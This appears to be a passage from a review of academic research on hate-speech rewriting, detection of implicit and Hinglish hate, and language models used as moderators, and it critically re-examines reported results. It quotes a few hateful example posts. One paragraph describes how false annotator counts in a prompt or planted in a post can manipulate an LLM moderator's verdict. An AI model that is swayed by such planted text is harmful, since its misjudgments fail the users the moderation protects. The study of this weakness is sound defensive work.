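In another test, the team ran original and rewritten posts through three hate detectors. The detectors' average confidence that a post was hateful fell by 0.03, 0.26 and 0.03. A rival system that produced mostly junk lowered it by 0.35 on one detector, so a drop is weak evidence of a good rewrite. The averages also include only pairs in which the detector classified both versions as hateful, so they leave out rewrites that it classified as not hateful.

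### Would suggestions help on a real platform?

The best evidence on prompting comes from a six-week randomized experiment on Twitter, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe in *Reconsidering Tweets*. It included 219,052 users who had tried to post an offensive reply in English. Half of them saw a message asking whether they wanted to review the reply before posting, and they could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

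The prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each against 6.20, and 12.9% fewer of them wrote five or more offensive replies during the experiment. They were also less likely to write offensive replies later. Their total number of replies didn't change significantly, which addresses the concern that prompts silence people.

Most prompts had no immediate effect, though. Users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revised replies that Katsaros and colleagues examined, 37 were milder, 60 were just as offensive and three were worse. In 18 cases the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. So about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply. Users also became more likely to ignore the prompt as they saw it more often.

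These results make it plausible that NACL could help, because accepting a suggested rewrite takes less effort than editing, and some of the 69% might do so. But the Twitter message did not suggest any wording, and a suggestion could also do harm if people who would have cancelled a reply posted the softened version instead. An experiment comparing no prompt, a plain prompt and a suggested rewrite would show which effect is larger.

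Masud and colleagues also argue that milder posts attract less attention. They trained a model on Reddit posts to predict the number of comments from features of the text alone, such as readability and sentiment. It predicted significantly fewer comments for the rewrites than for the originals. Nobody posted the rewrites, however, so the significance test shows only that the model's predictions differ between the two kinds of text. The team cites the Twitter experiment as further support, but that experiment measured what share of the replies to a tweet were offensive (2.9% for prompted users, 3.1% for the others), so it doesn't show that milder tweets get fewer replies.

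One objection to NACL is that softened hate is still hate, and is harder to catch because the slurs and open threats that filters recognize most easily are gone. Masud and colleagues reply that milder posts will spread less and are a step toward users becoming less hateful. However, the lower spread is only a prediction, and they have no data on whether users who accept a suggestion become less hateful over time. To limit misuse, they share the corpus only on request, although they published the models and code.

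The objection is strongest for posts whose claim is itself hateful, such as the one about natives and Europeans. It is weaker for the tweet about "putting it out there", where only the insults were hateful. NACL would be safest if it offered rewrites only when the hate is limited to insults and used a plain warning for other posts.

### What became of the Wipro deployment

According to the 2022 abstract, Wipro AI was deploying the tool "in a real-world setting", but the body of the paper describes only a prototype that Wipro was testing for consistency and scalability. The prototype worked like a spell checker, scoring a post as the user typed and suggesting a milder version. In the paper's most realistic test, 25 people typed in 100 hateful texts of their own, and the average intensity after rewriting was 3.24.

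Three years later, Masud described NACL in her thesis as a proof of concept that "has not been tested at scale", and listed web plugins as future work. Wipro may have continued its own tests, but there is no sign that the public ever used the tool.

### Rewriting with prompted language models

A developer building such a tool now would probably not train NACL's three stages. *HCDIR* (2023) already combined some of the steps by using the words that most influenced a hate detector's decision to guide the rewrite. Large language models can perform the whole task from a written instruction.

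In *HateRephrase*, Agarwal, Chen and Sastry (2023) tested four language models on all 3,027 posts in the NACL corpus. They instructed the models to remove the hate from each post while keeping its meaning, and to reduce the intensity only if that was impossible. GPT-3.5 did best, and adding three examples to the instruction worked better than adding a definition of hate speech or step-by-step reasoning. Two annotators rated 30 rewrites from each of four sources without knowing the source, and they preferred GPT-3.5's rewrites to the human ones in the corpus.

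This comparison was small and didn't include NACL, but it still undermines NACL's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human rewrites that a 2023 model could already improve on. It is still hard to decide what a rewrite should keep. In one example that Agarwal and colleagues gave the models, a sentence accusing Muslim immigrants of rape, terrorism and "Halal" becomes "We let in some muslims who commit crimes." The new sentence no longer treats a dietary rule as a crime, but it still encourages readers to associate Muslims with crime.

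More recent work uses rewriting to clean up text for language models. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), Llama models rewrote up to 20,000 samples from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about minorities. An automatic scorer rated at most 0.01% of the results as toxic. Removing what a scorer recognizes as toxic is therefore nearly solved, but preserving the meaning is still difficult. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes the same trade-off that NACL faced, in which strong control damages the meaning and weak control leaves subtle toxicity behind. Its method generates several rewrites at different levels of randomness and ranks them to find the best balance.

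### Replying instead of rewriting

Counterspeech, the group's other way of intervening, doesn't need the cooperation of the person who posted the hate, but a good reply is as hard to judge as a good rewrite. For their benchmark CSEval, Hengle and colleagues had a language model draft instructions for scoring replies, then checked the drafts against expert ratings and revised them. The resulting scores agreed with the experts better than ROUGE did. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) has since used CSEval's ratings of 1,400 human-written replies to test language models as judges. The five experts who gave those ratings were in their twenties and had published papers or written theses on hate speech and counterspeech. Using researchers as raters is common in the field, according to Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies for *Can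 NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) and worked with five organizations that fight online abuse of women. Early datasets relied on staff of such organizations, while 26 of the studies used the researchers themselves or other academics to label or evaluate replies. A model's high score on CSEval therefore reflects researchers' judgment, and the people whom the hate targets may want something different from a reply.

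## Detecting implied and code-mixed hate

Suggesting a milder wording for a hateful post, or replying to it, first requires recognizing it as hateful. NACL relied on another program for this, and its corpus excluded posts with no explicit hate span. Masud, Chakraborty and their colleagues studied these harder posts in later projects, beginning with a new dataset.

### Tweets collected by topic

*Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues, 2023) presents GOTHate (Geo-political Topical Hate), a dataset of 51,367 tweets by 25,796 users in English, Hindi and Hinglish. Researchers had built most earlier datasets by searching for slurs, so a model could do well on them just by recognizing the slurs. Kulkarni and colleagues instead searched for seven political topics, including Brexit and the 2020 Delhi riots, and labelled the results. An earlier Hinglish study by Sengupta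 and others in the group trained a model on several related tasks at once, such as detecting aggression.

Each tweet in GOTHate has one of four labels. A tweet is labelled hateful only if it attacks a vulnerable group, meaning one with a history of oppression. The offensive label covers insults to anyone. A provocative tweet contains no insult but blames a group for an event, calls for action against it or implies a boycott. The rest are neutral. If several labels fitted, the annotators chose the most serious. The dataset contains 3,715 hateful tweets (7.2%), 8,070 offensive, 10,556 provocative and 29,026 neutral.

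Two researchers and a lexicographer refined the guidelines on 1,000 tweets until their agreement reached 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha. Ten professional annotators then labelled the whole collection, with an average agreement of 0.71 in spot checks. That is higher than the 0.58 for the group's 2020 tweets, but some labels still look wrong. The paper's appendix gives, as an example of hate, a tweet that deplores the killing of Muslims in Delhi and asks the government to restore normal life.

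Collecting posts by topic made the classes hard to separate. A simple classifier based on word counts had a macro-F1 of 0.39 on GOTHate, against 0.55 on another four-class dataset. Collecting by topic also made GOTHate somewhat more useful for training classifiers to use on other datasets. With the labels reduced to two, a classifier trained on GOTHate had an AUC of 0.645 on the 2020 tweets, while one trained on the 2020 tweets had an AUC of 0.512 on GOTHate, which is close to guessing.

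### Adding the author and the network

HEN-mBERT (History-Exemplar-Network infused mBERT) starts from mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages, and adds three contextual signals:

- **Example posts.** The system retrieves the labelled tweets whose meaning is closest to the new one.
- **The author's history.** A network with a memory reads the author's tweets from around the same time, in order.
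- **The author's network.** The system takes up to 100 each of the author's most central followers, followed accounts and retweeters, and summarizes their positions in the wider network.

The model uses each signal to weight the words of the tweet, then combines the three results to choose a label.

Kulkarni and colleagues report an F1 score for hate about five points above that of the best earlier model, ARHNet, which also uses the author's position in the network. Their precision and recall figures imply that the test set had 372 hateful tweets, which makes it possible to work out what the gain means:

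| Model | Hateful tweets found | False alarms | F1 for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90 | 182 | 0.280 |
| ARHNet | 110 | 287 | 0.286 |
| HEN-mBERT | 115 | 196 | 0.337 |

HEN-mBERT found only five more hateful tweets than ARHNet but raised 91 fewer false alarms. It still missed 257 of the 372 hateful tweets. Its macro-F1 over all four classes was 0.495, compared with 0.472 for mBERT.

The example posts helped most. Alone, they raised the F1 for hate to 0.309, compared with 0.289 for the history and 0.283 for the network. This is convenient for a platform because the examples come from the training data and require no information about the author.

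The team used a single random seed, so part of the gain could be luck. They also didn't test the model with a stranger's history as a control. The tweet author's history includes tweets posted after the one being judged, and the network includes people who retweeted it. A moderator would have neither when the tweet is posted. The tool the team was developing with Wipro AI would use the latest available tweets instead, so its accuracy might differ.

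In one example, HEN-mBERT correctly flagged an anti-Muslim tweet that mBERT had missed, which the team attributes to the user's many similar posts. Relying on a user's other posts could also lead the model to flag a harmless tweet by someone who is hateful only on other subjects.

### Why implied hate looks harmless

BERT turns each post into a list of numbers that act as coordinates, placing posts with similar wording and meaning near one another. Implicit hate uses everyday vocabulary, so it should lie closer to harmless posts than explicit hate does.

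Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023), in *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, checked this on three English datasets: LatentHatred and AbuseEval, both from Twitter, and ImpGab, from Gab. In all three, implicit hate was on average closer to harmless posts than explicit hate was. The difference was only 0.5% to 3%, so these distances explain little of why implicit hate is so much harder to detect.

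### How FiADD works

Their method, FiADD (Focused Inferential Adaptive Density Discrimination), changes these positions during training. It requires the implied meaning of every implicit post to be written out. LatentHatred already included these meanings, and the team wrote them for the 798 implicit posts in AbuseEval and the 404 in ImpGab. For a post claiming that Black people get their information from rap and sports and don't read, the annotators wrote, "Black people don't read books. Black people are less intellectual."

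BERT itself stays fixed. A small trainable layer compresses its 768 numbers per post to 128, and a clustering program divides each class into three subgroups. Training then does three things:

1. **Pull.** It moves an implicit post towards the centre of its own subgroup and towards the centre of that subgroup's spelled-out meanings.
2. **Push.** It moves the post away from nearby subgroups of the other classes.
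3. **Weight.** It gives more weight to posts that lie near the boundary with another class.

In simplified form, the objective is:

closeness at distance *d* = *e*^(−*d*²/2σ²)

*p* = *e*^(−α) × (closeness to own subgroup + closeness to spelled-out meanings) / (total closeness to the other classes' subgroups)

*L* = ½ × ordinary classification loss + ½ × average of [−(1 − *p*)² × log *p*]

Here σ measures how spread out the posts are, and α sets the margin between classes. The term for spelled-out meanings drops out for explicit and harmless posts. The factor (1 − *p*)² weights a difficult post with *p* = 0.4 by 0.36, but an easy one with *p* = 0.9 by only 0.01.

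The formula as printed is flawed because it can give a very easy post more weight than a difficult one. *p* is a ratio, not a true probability, and it exceeds 1 when a post is much closer to its own subgroup than to the others. At *p* = 3, for example, the factor is 4. The code may cap *p*, but no cap appears in the paper.

New posts need no explanation. The trained layer places them, and an ordinary classifier chooses the label.

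### Did implicit detection improve?

The team compared FiADD with the ordinary loss, using both BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from offensive Reddit communities. On the two-class task of separating hate from non-hate, the better of two FiADD variants raised BERT's macro-F1 by 0.6 points on LatentHatred, 2.5 on ImpGab and 0.6 on AbuseEval.

Separating implicit hate, explicit hate and harmless posts was harder. These are the F1 scores for the implicit class, with the full version of FiADD:

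| Dataset | BERT | BERT with FiADD | HateBERT | HateBERT with FiADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentHatred | 0.558 | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| ImpGab | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.111 | 0.091 |
| AbuseEval | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.222 |

Each figure comes from the best of three runs, chosen by overall macro-F1. Under the heading "Does FiADD really improve implicit hate detection?", the paper concludes that it does, because FiADD beat the ordinary loss in 32 of 36 comparisons. But these comparisons use macro-F1 over all classes, and each counts as a success if either FiADD variant beats the ordinary loss.

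The implicit scores for the individual runs show the opposite. In the three-way task, the full version scored below the ordinary loss in 13 of 18 runs, and averaged 0.278 compared with 0.288 for the ordinary loss. The variant without spelled-out meanings scored above the ordinary loss in nine runs and below it in the other nine.

After training with FiADD, implicit posts and their spelled-out meanings overlapped almost completely on all three datasets, as intended. This didn't help more partly because an implicit post that already lies near explicit hate can end up in the explicit class, an error Masud and colleagues describe. That error doesn't lower the score on the two-way task, where both classes count as hate, which fits the better results there. The evidence therefore supports FiADD more as a modest aid to finding hate than as a way of recognizing which hate is implicit.

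### Explaining the stereotype

A moderator who doesn't see why a post is hateful may need an explanation more than a label. In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) trained BART, the model NACL uses for rewriting, to state the stereotype a post implies. One version also receives labels for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack from a separate classifier. Another receives human labels from the dataset, such as the target group.

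Twenty people compared the first version with GPT-3.5 on 17 posts. Tox-BART's explanations were more specific (3.67 against 3.27 out of 5) and named the right target more often (78% against 49%). For a post accusing Black people of shoplifting, Tox-BART generated "black people are thieves", while GPT-3.5 generated only "Racist stereotype about black people".

The more important result comes from the paper's experiment with knowledge-graph facts. To each post, Yadav and colleagues added the 20 best-matched facts, the 20 worst-matched or 20 random ones. They used two graphs, the general ConceptNet and StereoKG, which collects stereotypes from social media, and two sets of posts, LatentHatred and SBIC. The BLEU scores were:

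| Facts added | SBIC, ConceptNet | SBIC, StereoKG | LatentHatred, ConceptNet | LatentHatred, StereoKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.2 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Best-matched | 68.4 | 63.6 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Worst-matched | 69.0 | 60.3 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Random | 69.7 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 47.3 |

In three of the four settings, random facts did at least as well as the best-matched ones. On LatentHatred, adding any facts raised the score by eight points or more, so the improvement can't have come from their relevance.

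This doesn't show that good facts would be useless, because even the best-matched facts were poor. Two experts rated how well the facts could explain the stereotype, and the ConceptNet facts for LatentHatred averaged 0.3 and 0.2 on a five-point scale. A search that matches words in the post will rarely find the unstated idea behind it.

Tox-BART's own signal has a similar weakness. When the team replaced the toxicity scores with random numbers, BLEU on SBIC barely moved, from 64.9 to 64.7, and ROUGE rose slightly. A third measure, of similarity in meaning, fell by 1.7 points. Reversing the "severe toxicity" label raised BLEU to 74.6, higher than any system's score in the main comparison. BART with no added signal also beat both versions of Tox-BART on SBIC.

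### Language models as judges

By 2024 a moderator could ask a general language model whether a post was hateful. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how information placed before the question affects the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model, on posts in English, Arabic, French, German and Hindi. Both models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

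Naming the country where someone made a statement brought Flan-T5's labels closer to those of annotators from all five countries tested. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore. Naming the language also helped GPT-3.5, raising its agreement with human labels on Hindi posts from 0.242 to 0.371 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team asked the question in Hindi, agreement was only 0.018 without the language named and 0.031 with it.

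GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of posts hateful when assigned the persona of a man, 58% with that of a non-binary person and 64% with that of a Black person. The team had only majority labels for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the model imitated each group accurately or exaggerated its views.

Other prompts included a person's verdict. GPT-3.5 agreed 77% of the time when the prompt stated that a lower-caste person had found a Hindi post hateful, and 53% of the time when the person was upper-caste. This measures deference to a stated opinion rather than imitation of the person who holds it.

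Invented flag counts had a large effect. Flan-T5 called 56% of posts hateful without a count, 81% when told that all annotators had found the post hateful, and 11% when told that all had found it harmless. Even a claim that 25% had found it hateful raised the share to 67%. A coordinated group could exploit this by mass-reporting a harmless post, and an author could write a false count into the post itself. Masud and colleagues advise leaving such counts out of prompts unless someone has checked them, and masking any that authors insert.

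### Newer results on Hinglish

In *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025) argue that large language models now outperform BERT-type models. This Chakraborty is Abhijnan Chakraborty of IIT Kharagpur, not Tanmoy. The paper's dataset, IndoHateMix, has 11,725 posts from Koo, an Indian microblogging site, many in Hinglish. After fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples, the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time, compared with 73% and 74% for two multilingual BERT-type models. Even fine-tuned on only a tenth of the training data, LLaMA beat mBERT.

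The advantage depends on that training. GPT-4o-mini, which received only an instruction, had an accuracy of 76% but a lower F1 score than mBERT (0.72 against 0.77). The comparison also omits HingBERT, a BERT model trained on Hindi-English text. In *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification*, Jagdale, Khade and colleagues (2024) found that HingBERT was better than standard BERT at detecting hate in such text. IndoHateMix also defines hate broadly. One example labelled hateful merely complains that party leaders embrace a "stupid friend", which would hardly count as hate under GOTHate's guidelines.

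Singh and colleagues also tested their models on the tweets in LatentHatred. FiADD's best macro-F1 for separating hate from non-hate on this dataset was 0.71, while ordinary fine-tuned mBERT reached an F1 of 0.76 and LLaMA 0.81. The teams divided the data differently, but the ten-point gap between FiADD and LLaMA is much larger than any improvement FiADD achieved. Keeping BERT fixed probably lowered FiADD's score by more than its special loss raised it.

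Later work on implied hate examines false claims. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, including Akhtar, 2026) collects 4,530 comments that express hate through debunked stories, such as a claim that a religious group spread COVID-19 on purpose. GPT-4 first translated the Hinglish comments into English, so the dataset tests reasoning about implied hate without the difficulty of mixed language. GPT-4 also wrote an explanation of each comment's target, intent and likely effect, and reviewers checked samples of 10 to 15% from each batch.

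### Hate written by language models

All these detectors learned from posts that people wrote. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and others published in 2022, was an early large collection of implicit hate written by a language model. Masud and her co-authors left it out of the FiADD experiments because it doesn't label implicit and explicit hate separately.

*Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation* (2024) describes a later test in which language models moderated text generated by other models. Accuracy ranged from about 86% to 97% on one set of hateful text, but was only 20% to 53% on another set, written to reflect the views of assigned personas. The moderating models may have missed hate in the second set, or the writing models may have produced text milder than its label implied. Having people label the generated text would show which explanation is correct.

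Masud and Tanmoy Chakraborty have studied a related problem, cultural bias in models' own output. Camellia, a 2026 benchmark described on *Sarah Masud*, tests for this bias in nine Asian languages with 19,530 names of people, foods and other items tied to Asian or Western cultures. Different families of models linked different cultures with positive or negative sentiment, a bias that can shape answers containing no hate speech.

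Safety classifiers, the programs that screen what users send to a language model and what it writes back, cover few Indian languages. In *UNITYAI-GUARD*, Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) note that Hindi is the only Indian language supported by Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, supports Hindi and Hinglish. Official support doesn't guarantee good results. On IndoHateMix, Perspective's accuracy was 70%, compared with the 62% that labelling everything "not hateful" would have scored.

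UnityAI-Guard covers Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Tamil. Beniwal and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 567,651 examples and tested them on 30,000 that native speakers had checked. The largest, with eight billion parameters, had F1 scores from 79% in Tamil to 89% in Marathi. Without fine-tuning, its score in Tamil was 19%. Its average after fine-tuning was 85%, only two points above mBERT's, and mBERT did better in Telugu and Tamil. The advantage of large models on IndoHateMix may not extend to every Indian language or to datasets this large.

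These figures probably overstate how well UnityAI-Guard would screen a chatbot. The team deliberately used text written by people, half of the test examples were toxic, and the labelling rules counted any text containing certain words as toxic. A chatbot that expressed a stereotype in polite Tamil would use none of those words.
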